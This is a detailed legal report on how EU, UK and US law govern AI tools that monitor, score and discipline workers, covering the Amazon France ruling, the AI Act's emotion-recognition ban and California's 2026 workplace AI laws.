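Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions that software takes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as dismissal. An employer can take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the worker has explicitly consented. Even then, the worker can usually demand human intervention and contest the outcome. The European Commission proposed rewording this article in November 2025, so readers should check the current text.

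Two 2023 court rulings weaken employers' common defence that a manager makes the final decision. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A vendor's score that managers nearly always follow looks similar, though the court has not ruled on a call-scoring tool. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's human review was little more than symbolic in cases where it had deactivated drivers for alleged fraud.

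The time a manager spends is a rough check on whether they reviewed the software's scores. If the software gives 30 ten-minute calls a failing score in a week, listening to them all takes five hours. A manager who confirms all 30 scores in 15 minutes has spent 30 seconds on each and cannot have reviewed them.

When software decides alone, the worker is also entitled to meaningful information about the logic involved. In a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice ruled that this means an intelligible account of how the system used the person's data to reach the result. A formula alone is not enough, and a company that claims trade secrecy must let a regulator or court weigh that claim.

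### The Amazon France Logistique case

The best guide to how these principles apply to performance data is a French case that began with inspections in November 2019. Amazon France Logistique runs Amazon's large warehouses in France, where workers carry scanners that record each task. The French data protection regulator, CNIL, fined the company €32 million on 27 December 2023. In its account of the case, *Employee monitoring* (2024), CNIL accepts that the demands of Amazon's business could justify the scanners, but objects to how closely the company measured workers and how much data it kept.

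The French regulator found three of Amazon's staff-monitoring indicators unlawful because they were too intrusive for legitimate interests to justify. Amazon called the conclusions factually incorrect and appealed to the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, Reuters reported in *Amazon appeals $34.6 million fine by French regulator over staff monitoring*. On 23 December 2025 the court reversed the regulator on all three, according to PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32m to €15m over warehouse monitoring*.

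| Indicator | What it flags | The regulator's objection | Why the court allowed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stow machine gun" | Two scans less than 1.25 seconds apart while storing items | It monitors storage work to the second | It looks for handling errors, sets no working speed and covers one of four direct tasks |
| "Idle time" | A scanner inactive for ten minutes or more | Workers may have to justify any interruption | It ignores shorter pauses and does not govern statutory breaks |
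| "Latency" | Shorter gaps in scanning | Workers may have to justify even very short pauses | It covers only the time just before and after scheduled breaks |

The regulator and the court seem to have understood the latency indicator differently. CNIL described it as flagging any interruption of one to ten minutes, which would include a worker stopping to stretch mid-shift, while the court described it much more narrowly. This probably explains part of their disagreement and is a good reason to define each indicator exactly in an impact assessment.

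Amazon lost on storage because it had kept every quality and productivity indicator for every worker, including temporary staff, for 31 days. The company said it needed the data to reassign and advise workers, plan shifts and evaluate performance, but the court found that it had not shown why those purposes required each indicator for the full 31 days, and called the breach serious negligence. The court also left in place several findings that Amazon had not contested, such as poor information for temporary workers and weak security for video footage. It cut the fine to €15 million, which GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *AMAZON FRANCE LOGISTIQUE* now lists. Commentary written before the appeal, including Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*, describes more of Amazon's monitoring as unlawful than the case now supports.

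Amazon listed coaching among its purposes. CNIL reasoned that a supervisor can use live data to help someone who is struggling that day, and that a summary for each worker, by week for example, is enough to identify training needs and follow progress. The court's ruling on storage is consistent with this reasoning, but the court based it on Amazon's failure to justify 31 days and did not set a shorter period.

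The hypothetical company should therefore not expect a court to let it keep 8,000 marks a month on each agent simply because they might be useful in a coaching session. It could keep weekly averages and delete the individual marks once the time for challenging them has passed. The French ruling offers more support for narrow indicators with a clear operational purpose, but marking everything an agent says goes well beyond flagging a scanner that has been idle for ten minutes. The ruling also binds only French authorities, and the court saw no need to ask the Court of Justice for an interpretation that would apply across the EU.

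### The ban on emotion recognition

The EU's AI Act adds rules that depend on what the software does. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) has banned AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons. Legislators doubted that such systems work and worried about employers' power over staff. Their doubt was justified, because the systems' accuracy falls sharply on unfamiliar speakers. The ban covers employers as well as vendors and, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, applies from recruitment to dismissal.

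The European Commission published guidelines on the ban on 4 February 2025. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the article means. But regulators use them, and one of their examples is close to the vendor's optional module. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Prohibited practices* that under the guidelines a call centre may not use webcams and voice recognition to track employees' emotions, such as anger. The guidelines also give the example of a supermarket whose cameras track whether staff are happy, according to HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*.

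#### Voice and text

The Act defines an emotion recognition system by its use of biometric data, meaning data drawn from a person's physical or behavioural characteristics, such as the voice or face. The ban's wording does not mention biometric data, but the guidelines apply the same limit to the ban. On that reading, the ban covers software that infers irritation from an agent's voice but not software that labels the agent's transcribed words as negative.

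The legal line does not follow what workers care about, since either label could lower an agent's bonus. *Governing Mental-State Inference* (2026) notes that, on the Commission's current reading, systems that judge people's minds in comparable ways fall under different parts of the Act depending on whether they use biometric signals or language. A court could read the ban more broadly because the article itself contains no such limit, so an employer that relies on text sentiment takes a small risk.

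The guidelines also distinguish what anyone can observe from what the software infers. Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (2025) gives the example of a job candidate. Software may report that the candidate is smiling, but not conclude that the candidate is happy. It may also report a raised voice, as long as it does not infer an emotion from it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* reports that the guidelines treat attitude as equivalent to emotion, so calling the result an attitude does not help. A voice-based "friendliness" rating would probably be prohibited, and Patty's developers would face this problem if they brought tone detection to European restaurants.

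| What the tool does | Likely position under the guidelines |
|---|---|
| Infers from an agent's voice that they are irritated | Banned |
| Labels the agent's transcribed words as negative | Outside the ban |
| Reports that the agent spoke loudly | Outside the ban, unless the tool infers an emotion from it |
| Infers from a customer's voice that the customer is angry | Outside the ban if the tool does not track the agent's emotions too |
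| Detects that a driver is drowsy | Outside the ban, because fatigue is a physical state |
| Infers stress from typing patterns to monitor wellbeing | Banned, because keystrokes count as biometric data |

The fourth row needs care because customers and agents share a call. According to Bird & Bird's *New EU AI Act guidelines*, a call centre may track customers' emotions by voice only if it does not track employees' emotions at the same time. A vendor can do this if it stores each speaker's audio on a separate channel. A single microphone in a shop would also pick up the cashier, so the employer would need safeguards.

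Some language models now take audio directly, so scoring a worker on "showed empathy" may be lawful when the model uses a transcript but banned when it uses the recording. A buyer can find out which the tool uses by having someone read the same script twice, once warmly and once flatly. If the transcripts match but the empathy scores consistently differ, the tool is using the voice.

The law is less clear when emotion detection is a side feature of a product that an employer bought for something else, such as transcribing meetings. The Future of Privacy Forum considers this question unresolved. An employer can avoid it by having the vendor remove the feature, and should get written confirmation that the feature no longer runs in the background.

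#### The exceptions and the coaching loophole

The medical and safety exceptions are narrow. The guidelines limit safety to protecting life and health, which excludes preventing theft or fraud, and the employer cannot reuse the data for other purposes. BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* reports that monitoring general wellbeing, motivation, boredom or job satisfaction does not qualify either. A company therefore cannot justify the voice module as a way to spot burnout among its agents.

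The guidelines describe another exemption, for training. An employer may use emotion recognition to help staff improve if it does not share the results with HR and they do not affect assessment, promotion or the working relationship. This is close to a legal definition of developmental use. But the exemption appears nowhere in the Act or its recitals, as Technology's Legal Edge points out, so a court could reject it.

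The condition would also be hard to keep to. Technology's Legal Edge gives the example of a sales team whose software rates enthusiasm on calls, while the company ranks everyone on a monthly leaderboard and pays commission. If someone at the bottom later sues over pay or promotion, the employer would have to show that the emotion data had no influence. In the hypothetical company, team managers see every result and presumably write the appraisals, so the voice module fails the condition from the first day. To have any chance at the exemption, the company would have to restrict the results to the agent, or to a coach with no part in decisions about that agent.

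The maximum fine for breaking the ban is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller firms, it is whichever is lower. A large company with a turnover of €1 billion could be fined up to €70 million.

#### Outside the ban, but not outside the law

Text sentiment analysis remains subject to the GDPR, which regulators used against emotion analysis before the AI Act existed. In 2022 the Hungarian data protection authority fined Budapest Bank for analysing emotions in customer calls and ordered it to stop. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the authority treated the voice analysis as ordinary personal data and still found that the bank had broken several GDPR rules. It also called for employees' interests to be weighed separately because of their subordinate position. Its reasoning did not depend on biometric data, so an employer that switches from voice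 to text still has to show that the analysis is necessary and fair.

Discrimination law applies as well. Technology's Legal Edge notes that software could mark down people whose first language is not English, and that employers must make reasonable adjustments when a practice puts disabled staff at a disadvantage. A neurodivergent agent with an unusual way of speaking could challenge a scoring criterion that penalises this without proving that the employer intended harm.

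### High-risk duties from December 2027

The AI Act allows most software that evaluates workers but classes it as high-risk. Annex III covers systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, allocate tasks according to individual behaviour, or affect promotion and dismissal. A call-scoring tool fits this description even if its vendor sells it for coaching. The Act exempts some systems that do only minor preparatory work, but never those that profile people, and the GDPR's definition of profiling includes evaluating performance at work.

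These duties were due to apply from August 2026, a date that older legal guides still give. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this category. The vendor will then have to manage risks, test accuracy, document the system and design it so that people can oversee it. The employer will have to:

- follow the vendor's instructions and watch how the system performs
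- give oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, where it controls them, unless data protection law requires otherwise
- tell workers and their representatives before it starts using the system

If a decision seriously harms a worker, the worker will be able to ask the employer to explain the system's role in it. This right is wider than Article 22 of the GDPR because it applies even if a manager made the decision based on the score.

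The rule on logs and the Amazon ruling on storage cover different things, though they appear to conflict. Logs are kept so that someone can trace how the system behaved. The rule does not entitle a team manager to look through six months of an agent's scores, and the company can keep the logs where only an auditor has access.

Systems already on the market before the deadline are exempt from the high-risk duties unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Replacing the underlying language model may well count as such a change, but no court has decided the question. A buyer can deal with this uncertainty by requiring the vendor to meet the duties from December 2027, however old the system is.

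The other provision concerns employers that repurpose software. For example, a vendor might sell a tool for analysing customers' complaints, with instructions that exclude staff evaluation. A company that uses it to rank agents has changed its purpose and made it a high-risk system, so the company takes on the vendor's duties as well as its own. Those duties include writing technical documentation, which few call centres could do for a language model.

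### Works councils and platform workers

The Dortmund agents may have a stronger protection than any of these. Under section 87 of Germany's Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the works council's agreement to introduce technical equipment designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court reads "designed to" as covering any equipment capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends, so a company can't avoid negotiating by calling the tool coaching.

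If the two sides do not agree, a conciliation board with an independent chair decides, and the company has to wait. A council can also bring in an expert at the employer's expense when it has to assess AI. The employer needs the council's consent for general principles of staff assessment, which could include the 40 criteria. The council can use these powers to negotiate how long marks are kept, who sees them and whether they can support a warning. However, agents have these protections only if they have elected a council, and many German workplaces have none.

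Scientific American lists Italy, Spain and France alongside Germany as countries that add their own protections to those in EU law. In Italy, for example, an employer generally needs a union agreement or official authorisation before installing equipment that could monitor staff remotely.

The EU has gone further for people who work through digital labour platforms, such as many food couriers. The Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, bans platforms from using automated systems to process personal data about workers' emotional or psychological state. The ban isn't limited to biometric data, so it covers sentiment in a courier's typed messages as well as in their voice. A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account, and workers can ask for a review and must get an answer within two weeks. A driver locked out of an app over a score, as Kearney described in Texas, would have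 a clear claim under such rules.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. States often miss such deadlines, and until a country acts, a courier there generally can't enforce the directive against a private company. The directive usually does not cover ordinary call centres, warehouses or restaurants, because their staff do not work through a platform.

The European Parliament asked the Commission in December 2025 to propose similar rules on algorithmic management for all workers. The same month, the Commission began consulting employers and unions on a planned Quality Jobs Act that could include them. Neither step creates duties for employers. The Platform Work Directive took five years to go from proposal to the deadline for putting it into national law. A general law proposed in late 2026 would reach workplaces around the end of 2031 if it followed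 the same timetable.

### What changes in Britain

The Leeds agents have most of the data protection rights described above, including those that limit why and how much data is collected and those that entitle workers to information about the data and access to it. In October 2023 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, published guidance on how these rights apply to monitoring at work. The ICO expects employers to choose the least intrusive way to achieve their aim, to explain the nature, extent and reasons for monitoring, and to ask workers or their representatives for their views unless there is a good reason not to. It also notes that people expect more privacy at home, which affects agents who take calls there.

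The ICO enforced these principles in 2024, when it ordered Serco Leisure to stop using facial recognition to check staff attendance, as Personnel Today's *New warning over use of AI as emotional recognition arrives* mentions. Serco could have used swipe cards, and it had not offered staff a clear alternative. The hypothetical company would face a similar question about why it could not coach agents with a sample of calls.

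Britain has relaxed the rule on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection provisions took effect in February 2026, lets an employer use software alone to make serious decisions on any ordinary lawful basis, including legitimate interests. It keeps the tight restrictions only for sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The employer must tell the worker about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it.

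A company could therefore let a score automatically trigger the loss of a bonus in Leeds, but in Dortmund it would first have to meet one of the three exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR. The Leeds agent's protections apply mostly after the decision has been made. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as automated if no human was meaningfully involved, and a manager who approves 30 failing scores in 15 minutes would probably not count as meaningfully involved. The ICO's monitoring guidance predates the Act, and its passages on automated decisions describe the older rules.

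Britain has no AI-specific law and leaves existing regulators to apply general principles, as Pannini and Benassi explain, so it has no equivalent of the EU's emotion recognition ban or high-risk duties. The company could lawfully consider the voice module in Leeds, but it would still need an impact assessment. The ICO also warned in 2022 that the technology was immature and could discriminate. Pannini and Benassi found agents who could not get a manager to review a score. They want British law to require meaningful human oversight, which would have helped those agents.

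The AI Act can apply to British firms, for instance if they sell a tool in the EU or if its output is used there. A call centre in Leeds that scores a sister team in Dublin cannot rely on British law for the Dublin agents. A company that runs one system for both cities has a practical reason to apply the stricter rules in both.

Consultation is the largest difference. British workers still have nothing like the German works council's right to withhold agreement, although Labour promised before the 2024 election that employers would have to negotiate over surveillance technology with unions or elected staff representatives. Where an employer recognises a union, the union can bargain over the tool. Otherwise, staff at a company with at least 50 employees can request a formal arrangement for information and consultation, which normally covers major changes in how work is organised. The request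 needs the support of 2% of employees, with a minimum of 15 people. In a British workforce of 100, 15 of the Leeds agents would have to sign. They would gain a right to be heard before the company decides, but not a veto.

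## Checking a tool against United States law

If the same company opened a third call centre in Columbus, Ohio, its compliance officer would find no general federal statute on monitoring at work. In nearly every state, an employer can dismiss someone for any reason that a specific law doesn't forbid, so firing a worker over an incorrect call score is usually lawful. The Week's *The (ongoing) fight against workplace AI surveillance* describes two bills from Bob Casey, then a senator for Pennsylvania, that would have made employers disclose their monitoring and stopped them collecting data on off-duty workers, but neither became law.

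Older laws give the agents in Columbus some protection, and each covers one thing a tool might do, such as recording a customer or marking down a disabled worker. Agents in Sacramento or Chicago have more protection because California and Illinois have added laws of their own.

### Recording customers and staff

The federal Wiretap Act, passed in 1968 and extended to electronic communications in 1986, prohibits intercepting a call unless one party consents. The agent is a party, so a signed handbook that says the company records calls is normally enough. American courts generally accept consent given as a condition of employment, although European regulators doubt that staff can consent freely to monitoring. The Act also exempts ordinary business use of telephone equipment, but an employer relying on that exemption has to stop listening once a call is clearly personal.

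About a dozen states, including California, require everyone's consent to record a confidential call, which is why so many companies announce at the start of a call that they may record it. The announcement matters in Columbus too, because California's Supreme Court ruled in 2006 that the state's law applied when a brokerage in Georgia recorded calls with Californian customers. A customer can claim $5,000 for each violation, so recording 200 calls without notice could cost $1 million.

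Restaurants and shops are harder to judge. A drive-through customer hears no announcement, but California protects a conversation only if the speakers could expect that nobody would overhear it, and an order shouted at a loudspeaker may not qualify. A sign next to the menu is an inexpensive way to reduce the legal risk.

A buyer who lets a vendor train its models on recorded calls takes a legal risk with customers as well as staff. In February 2025 a federal judge in California let callers to companies including Verizon and Hulu proceed with a lawsuit against Google, whose AI had processed their calls. The judge thought it was enough, at that stage, that Google was capable of using the calls for its own purposes.

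### Voiceprints and face scans

Illinois has the strictest biometric law in the country. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 covers fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of the face, hand or eye. Before collecting any of these, a company must say in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. Workers can sue without proving harm, and can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one.

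Courts generally understand a voiceprint as a measurement of the voice that could identify the speaker. A recording alone is not a voiceprint, so scoring a transcript should fall outside the Act. Software that tells speakers apart by sound, which a shop with a single microphone needs, may be covered. In 2022 a federal judge allowed a customer to sue McDonald's on the theory that its automated drive-through had collected a voiceprint. Cab cameras that map a driver's face raise the same question.

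In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled against the burger chain White Castle, holding that each fingerprint scan was a separate violation of the state's biometric privacy law. The company estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. In 2024 the legislature changed the law so that each person can recover only once for repeated collection by the same method. A chain with 500 Illinois workers would now owe up to $500,000 for negligently collecting their voiceprints, no matter how many shifts it recorded.

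### Monitoring and organising

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects most private-sector employees who act together over pay or conditions, whether or not they have a union. It excludes supervisors and independent contractors. Under long-standing rulings, an employer may not spy on organising or give workers the impression that it is doing so. A restaurant that uses headsets to check whether workers say "please" and "thank you" could therefore face legal trouble if a headset picks up two cooks discussing their pay, particularly if a manager then mentions the conversation.

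Some tools are designed to do things that come closer to breaking the law. *SB 947* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, mentions Perceptyx software that uses staff surveys and HR data to flag sites with a high "Union Vulnerability Index". Employers can't legally punish workers for organising, but predicting where they might organise isn't automatically illegal.

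The position of the federal labour board's general counsel on ordinary productivity monitoring has changed with the government. In October 2022 the general counsel, Jennifer Abruzzo, proposed that the board presume a violation where an employer's monitoring, taken as a whole, would discourage a reasonable worker from organising. The board never adopted the proposal, and the acting general counsel withdrew the memo in February 2025. The older rulings against spying remained in force. For most of 2025 the board also had too few members to decide cases, so a worker with a good complaint could have waited a long time for a decision.

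Unionised workers have a stronger position because their employer normally has to bargain before it introduces monitoring that could lead to discipline, unless the contract already lets it act alone. This is weaker than a German works council's right to withhold agreement, because an employer that bargains in good faith and reaches deadlock can usually go ahead.

### When a score penalises an accent or an impairment

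Nicolle Pillion answers patients' calls at Kaiser Permanente, the Californian health provider, where software scores empathy. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that she has struggled with the software because of her hoarse voice. Mayu Tobin-Miyaji, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), told Fast Company that scoring warmth is "sort of pseudoscience" and could penalise people for their accents or disabilities (EPIC, *Fast Company*).

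Two federal laws are relevant to such cases, and both cover employers with at least 15 staff. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 restricts tests that screen out disabled people unless the test is job-related and necessary, and it requires reasonable accommodation. A hoarse agent could ask the employer to have a person score the empathy criterion, or to drop it. But the agent would first have to show that the condition substantially limits an activity such as speaking, and mild hoarseness may not. The Act also restricts medical examinations of existing staff, so a buyer of fatigue headbands should check whether using them counts as a medical examination.

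Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans job discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Courts treat accent as closely tied to national origin, though the law doesn't mention it, and ask whether the accent really interferes with the job. A worker can also win without proving intent, by showing that a neutral rule has a disparate impact on one group.

Under a rule of thumb that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a group's pass rate below four-fifths of the best group's is a warning sign of adverse impact. Suppose agents need an average score of 85 to apply for promotion, and 90% of agents with a general American accent pass but only 68% of those with an Indian accent. The ratio is 68 ÷ 90, or 76%, which is below the 80% threshold. The employer would then have to show that the score is job-related and necessary, and could still lose if it had refused an equally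 good method with less adverse impact. Because error rates by accent differ so much between speech recognisers, an employer may struggle to defend its choice if a better one was available.

Federal enforcement of disparate-impact law has weakened since April 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to give these cases lower priority. Workers can still bring such claims themselves after filing a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission within 180 days, or 300 days in states with their own agency. To do so, they need a comparison between groups, which depends on data the employer holds.

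#### State AI laws in Illinois and Colorado

Illinois amended its Human Rights Act in 2024 to address AI directly, effective 1 January 2026. Employers may not use AI in a way that discriminates in hiring, promotion, discipline, dismissal or selection for training, and they must tell employees when they use it for those purposes. Because the law covers selection for training, an employer that uses call scores to pick who gets extra coaching has to give notice, even if the scores never go into a disciplinary file.

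Colorado's 2024 AI Act required companies to take reasonable care against discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions, including decisions about jobs. It also gave people notice and a chance to appeal. The legislature then postponed the law's start from February to June 2026 and took up a narrower replacement. Anyone relying on Colorado's protections should check the current text, because guides to the 2024 version may be out of date.

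### Speed quotas in warehouses

California's warehouse quota law, Assembly Bill 701, took effect on 1 January 2022. Employers with at least 100 workers at one warehouse or 1,000 across the state must give each worker a written description of every quota, including what can happen to someone who misses it. A quota may not prevent workers from taking meal and rest breaks, following safety rules or using the toilet, including a reasonable time to walk there and back.

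A worker who thinks a quota breaks these rules can ask for their last 90 days of speed data, and the employer has 21 days to provide it. The rule on toilets would have helped the Amazon worker whose manager excused 14 of 48 idle minutes and issued a warning for the other 34, if the worker could show that those 34 were also spent on toilet trips. New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have since passed similar laws.

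It can be hard to say what counts as a quota. In 2024 California's Labor Commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million for 59,017 violations at two warehouses, saying it had not given workers written quotas. Amazon appealed and said it has no fixed quotas because it compares workers with their peers. Its argument has some force, since an employer can't write down in advance a number that depends on how fast colleagues work that week. But a picker disciplined for being in the slowest 5% has missed a standard, and if the argument succeeded, any employer could avoid the law by ranking workers against each other.

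### California's "No Robo Bosses" law

Laws on quotas and discrimination don't cover the ordinary case of a manager warning an agent because the software gave a low score. California is the first state to regulate this directly, and it took two attempts.

The California Legislature passed the first version, *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025), in September 2025, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 13 October. In his veto message, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprints, Newsom agreed that unregulated systems could harm workers in some cases. But he objected to "unfocused notification requirements" that would apply to "even the most innocuous tools", and to a restriction on customer ratings that could have stopped employers from rewarding good staff.

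The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, then introduced a narrower one, Senate Bill 947, which dropped the requirement to notify workers before using a system and the limits on customer ratings. It passed the Senate 28 to 10 and the Assembly 53 to 14, according to McNerney's office. Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027.

GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, but the summary at the top of the page differs a good deal from it and fits an earlier draft. The final amendments removed much of what the unions had wanted, as a comparison with the version the committee analysed in June shows.

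| | June 2026 draft | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Which decisions | Discipline, dismissal and deactivation of an account | Discipline and dismissal |
| Human check | An independent investigation | Corroboration, which may use the data behind the score |
| What a worker can get | A copy of the last 12 months of data | A "meaningful, objective description" of the data |
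| Predicting workers' behaviour | Banned if meant for employment decisions | No general ban |

Under the remaining provisions, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss anyone. An employer that relies "primarily" on one must have a person corroborate the result, and can't use the score if that person finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must give the worker a separate written notice in plain language, with the name or contact details of a person who can explain more. Once someone shows that a system played a part in the decision, the employer must prove that it complied or didn't rely primarily on the score.

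In a store like Kearney's in Texas, where a driving score below 85 leads to a write-up, this would require a reviewer to throw out the score if they knew the driver had braked to avoid a collision.

The human check can miss transcription errors, though, because a manager may corroborate a score with "data that was collected or used to produce" it. If the transcript is wrong, a manager who only rereads it will repeat the mistake, and the law doesn't explicitly require the manager to listen to the audio.

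The enacted law also leaves out pay. The committee's analysis cites delivery-van cameras that wrongly penalised drivers when other cars cut them off, so the drivers lost their bonuses. The law would probably not have helped them, because a lost bonus is not a dismissal or, on most readings, discipline. The law doesn't cover shifts, rankings or leaderboards either.

It is also unclear which numbers count as the output of an automated decision system. The definition covers scores that are derived from data analytics or AI and help a manager decide, which clearly includes a language model's score for a call. The definition excludes calculators and databases, so a warehouse may argue that its items-per-hour figures are excluded because they only require division.

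#### The arguments for and against

Unions, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and other supporters told the committee that employers already let software make decisions. They cited a 2025 survey by ResumeBuilder, a company that helps people write CVs, in which 60% of managers used AI for important decisions about staff. Of those, 20% let it decide without human input, which is 12% of all managers surveyed. If the survey is roughly right, the ban on relying solely on software applies to only a minority of managers. The corroboration rule matters more because it applies to managers who look at a score and agree with it.

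Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that the bill regulated low-risk tools, that small employers would face lawsuits over any misstep, and that it would discourage technology that could reduce bias in decisions. Some of these objections were fair to the June draft, but they are weaker against the enacted law, because an employer that never uses scores to discipline anyone has almost nothing to do under it. The expense falls on employers that use scores for discipline, and a manager who has to defend a dismissal would want corroboration anyway.

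Penalties are only $500 per violation. A company that dismissed 40 people without proper notices would owe $20,000 if each dismissal counted as one violation, less than many firms spend on the software. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages and court orders. The text gives workers no explicit right to sue, but a 2004 state law lets employees pursue penalties for many labour violations on the state's behalf, and they will probably try to use it here.

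A union can waive the protections in exchange for other contract terms, but only if the contract states the waiver clearly and provides its own protection from algorithmic management.

### Emotions and bathrooms

Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1883 on the same day. It bans employers from using AI surveillance tools on employees to recognise, infer or predict a person's emotional state, or to collect neural data, according to the text on GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) page. The bill sets no start date, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027, like most California laws.

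ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, described California's ban as covering predictions from biometric data. The enacted text has no such limit, so it is potentially broader than the European ban as regulators interpret it. Software that labels an agent "frustrated" based on transcribed words falls outside the European ban, but California forbids inferring an emotional state from an employee's communications. Plain positive and negative labels are harder to classify, because a vendor can say that they describe the words and not the speaker.

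Whether the ban helps Pillion depends on what an empathy score measures. A vendor would say it measures a skill, but if the software scores empathy by judging how caring a voice sounds, a regulator could reasonably say it infers feelings. No court has had the chance to decide.

The law doesn't stop employers from using surveillance tools "to ensure safety", so it probably allows drowsiness cameras. It is less clear whether it allows headbands that read brainwaves, because the ban on neural data would mean little if every safety purpose were exempt.

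In *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026), the California Farm Bureau complained that the bill severely restrained productivity monitoring and worksite access controls. The enacted text restricts these only if the tool infers emotions or reads neural data. Earlier drafts were much broader. Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection staff listed bans on drawing inferences from a person's gait and on inferring that workers had engaged in protected activity, but the enacted text contains neither. The Farm Bureau also said that the bill lets employees sue. The text is unclear on this because it assigns enforcement to officials but also mentions penalties that an employee may recover.

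Assembly Bill 1331 shrank even more. In 2025 it covered bathrooms, locker rooms, break rooms, cafeterias and lactation spaces, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1331*. The law reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1331* (2026) covers only bathrooms. Employers may not monitor workers there, and workers can usually leave their devices outside, but employers may still check the devices for entry and exit. A headset therefore may not listen in the bathroom, but the system can apparently still record how long the worker was away.

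Johnson reports that unions won seven of the nine AI bills they pressed for and that Newsom vetoed the other two, which concerned health care workers. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) called the four bills it sponsored the first of their kind in the country, including one that concerns notice of AI-related layoffs. Its Massachusetts counterpart urged that state to follow. Since 2022, New York employers have had to give staff written notice of electronic monitoring of phones, email and internet use, and New York City requires bias audits of automated tools used in hiring and promotion. Neither rule limits how an employer uses a coaching score in a disciplinary meeting.

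State AI laws may also face a federal challenge. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to contest them in court. The order can't repeal a state law, but the task force's lawsuits could delay one.

### What California's privacy agency requires

California finalised two sets of AI regulations in 2025, according to a law-firm note in Mondaq, *California Governor Vetoes Bill That Would Have Required Employers to Provide Notice*. One applies the state's discrimination law to automated systems. The other, from the California Privacy Protection Agency, covers businesses with revenue above about $27 million and some smaller ones that handle a lot of data.

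From 1 January 2027, a business that uses technology to replace human judgement in decisions on hiring, pay, work allocation, promotion or dismissal must tell people beforehand, explain the logic on request and, with exceptions, let them opt out. Unlike the No Robo Bosses law, these rules cover pay. But they don't apply if the decision involves a person who understands the technology's output, considers other information and has authority to change the decision. An employer can therefore avoid the rules by having a manager review decisions in this way, which is a fairly good outcome for the worker.

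The agency also requires a risk assessment before a business uses automated processing to infer someone's performance at work from systematic observation. A coaching tool fits that description whether or not a score ever affects a decision. The employer has to weigh the risks against the benefits, much as it would in Dortmund, but it doesn't need anyone's agreement. Employers have until the end of 2027 to assess tools they were using before 2026.

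Employees of these businesses can ask for their personal information too. The No Robo Bosses law excuses employers from duplicating similar notices under other state laws, but not from following the privacy agency's rules or giving warehouse quota notices.

### Amazon's drivers in Colorado

All of these laws depend on who the employer is, and delivery drivers in Colorado have spent more than three years trying to settle that question. In May 2023, three current and former drivers sued Amazon, alleging that its delivery quotas and constant monitoring, including tracking of their faces and eyes, left them no time for breaks and that they urinated in bottles as a result.

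In their amended complaint, the plaintiffs sued for unpaid wages over missed rest breaks, unpaid minimum wages and overtime, civil theft, and violations of a Denver wage-theft ordinance. They also planned a discrimination claim, arguing that women cannot easily urinate in a bottle. They did not claim that the monitoring was illegal. They rely on law about rest, and cite the surveillance as part of how Amazon allegedly kept them from resting.

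Amazon says the drivers work for the small delivery companies it contracts with, called Delivery Service Partners, and formally they do. According to the complaint, though, Amazon recruits drivers, sets their routes and the order of deliveries, monitors how they drive, and drops contractors whose drivers fall short. Public Justice, a legal advocacy group on the drivers' side, argues that this lets Amazon control drivers as an employer would without taking on the liability.

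Amazon asked the court to send the case to private arbitration, relying on agreements the drivers had signed when they registered with the contractors. The agreements didn't name Amazon and required each driver to bring claims alone. In a September 2024 *Order*, Judge Nina Wang of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado held that Amazon could invoke them anyway, partly because it was so closely involved with the contractors and drivers. She noted that the drivers deliver Amazon's packages in Amazon-branded vehicles and uniforms "under Amazon's supervision". The drivers could use the same facts when the court considers who employed them.

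The company didn't get the arbitration it wanted. The Federal Arbitration Act exempts transportation workers engaged in interstate commerce, and Judge Wang found that the drivers qualified. Colorado law also barred the court from sending most of the wage claims to arbitration, and she left the discrimination and class-action questions for later. A call agent or a cook who had signed the same agreement probably wouldn't have that exemption, and would have to challenge a score alone before an arbitrator, without colleagues' records for comparison.

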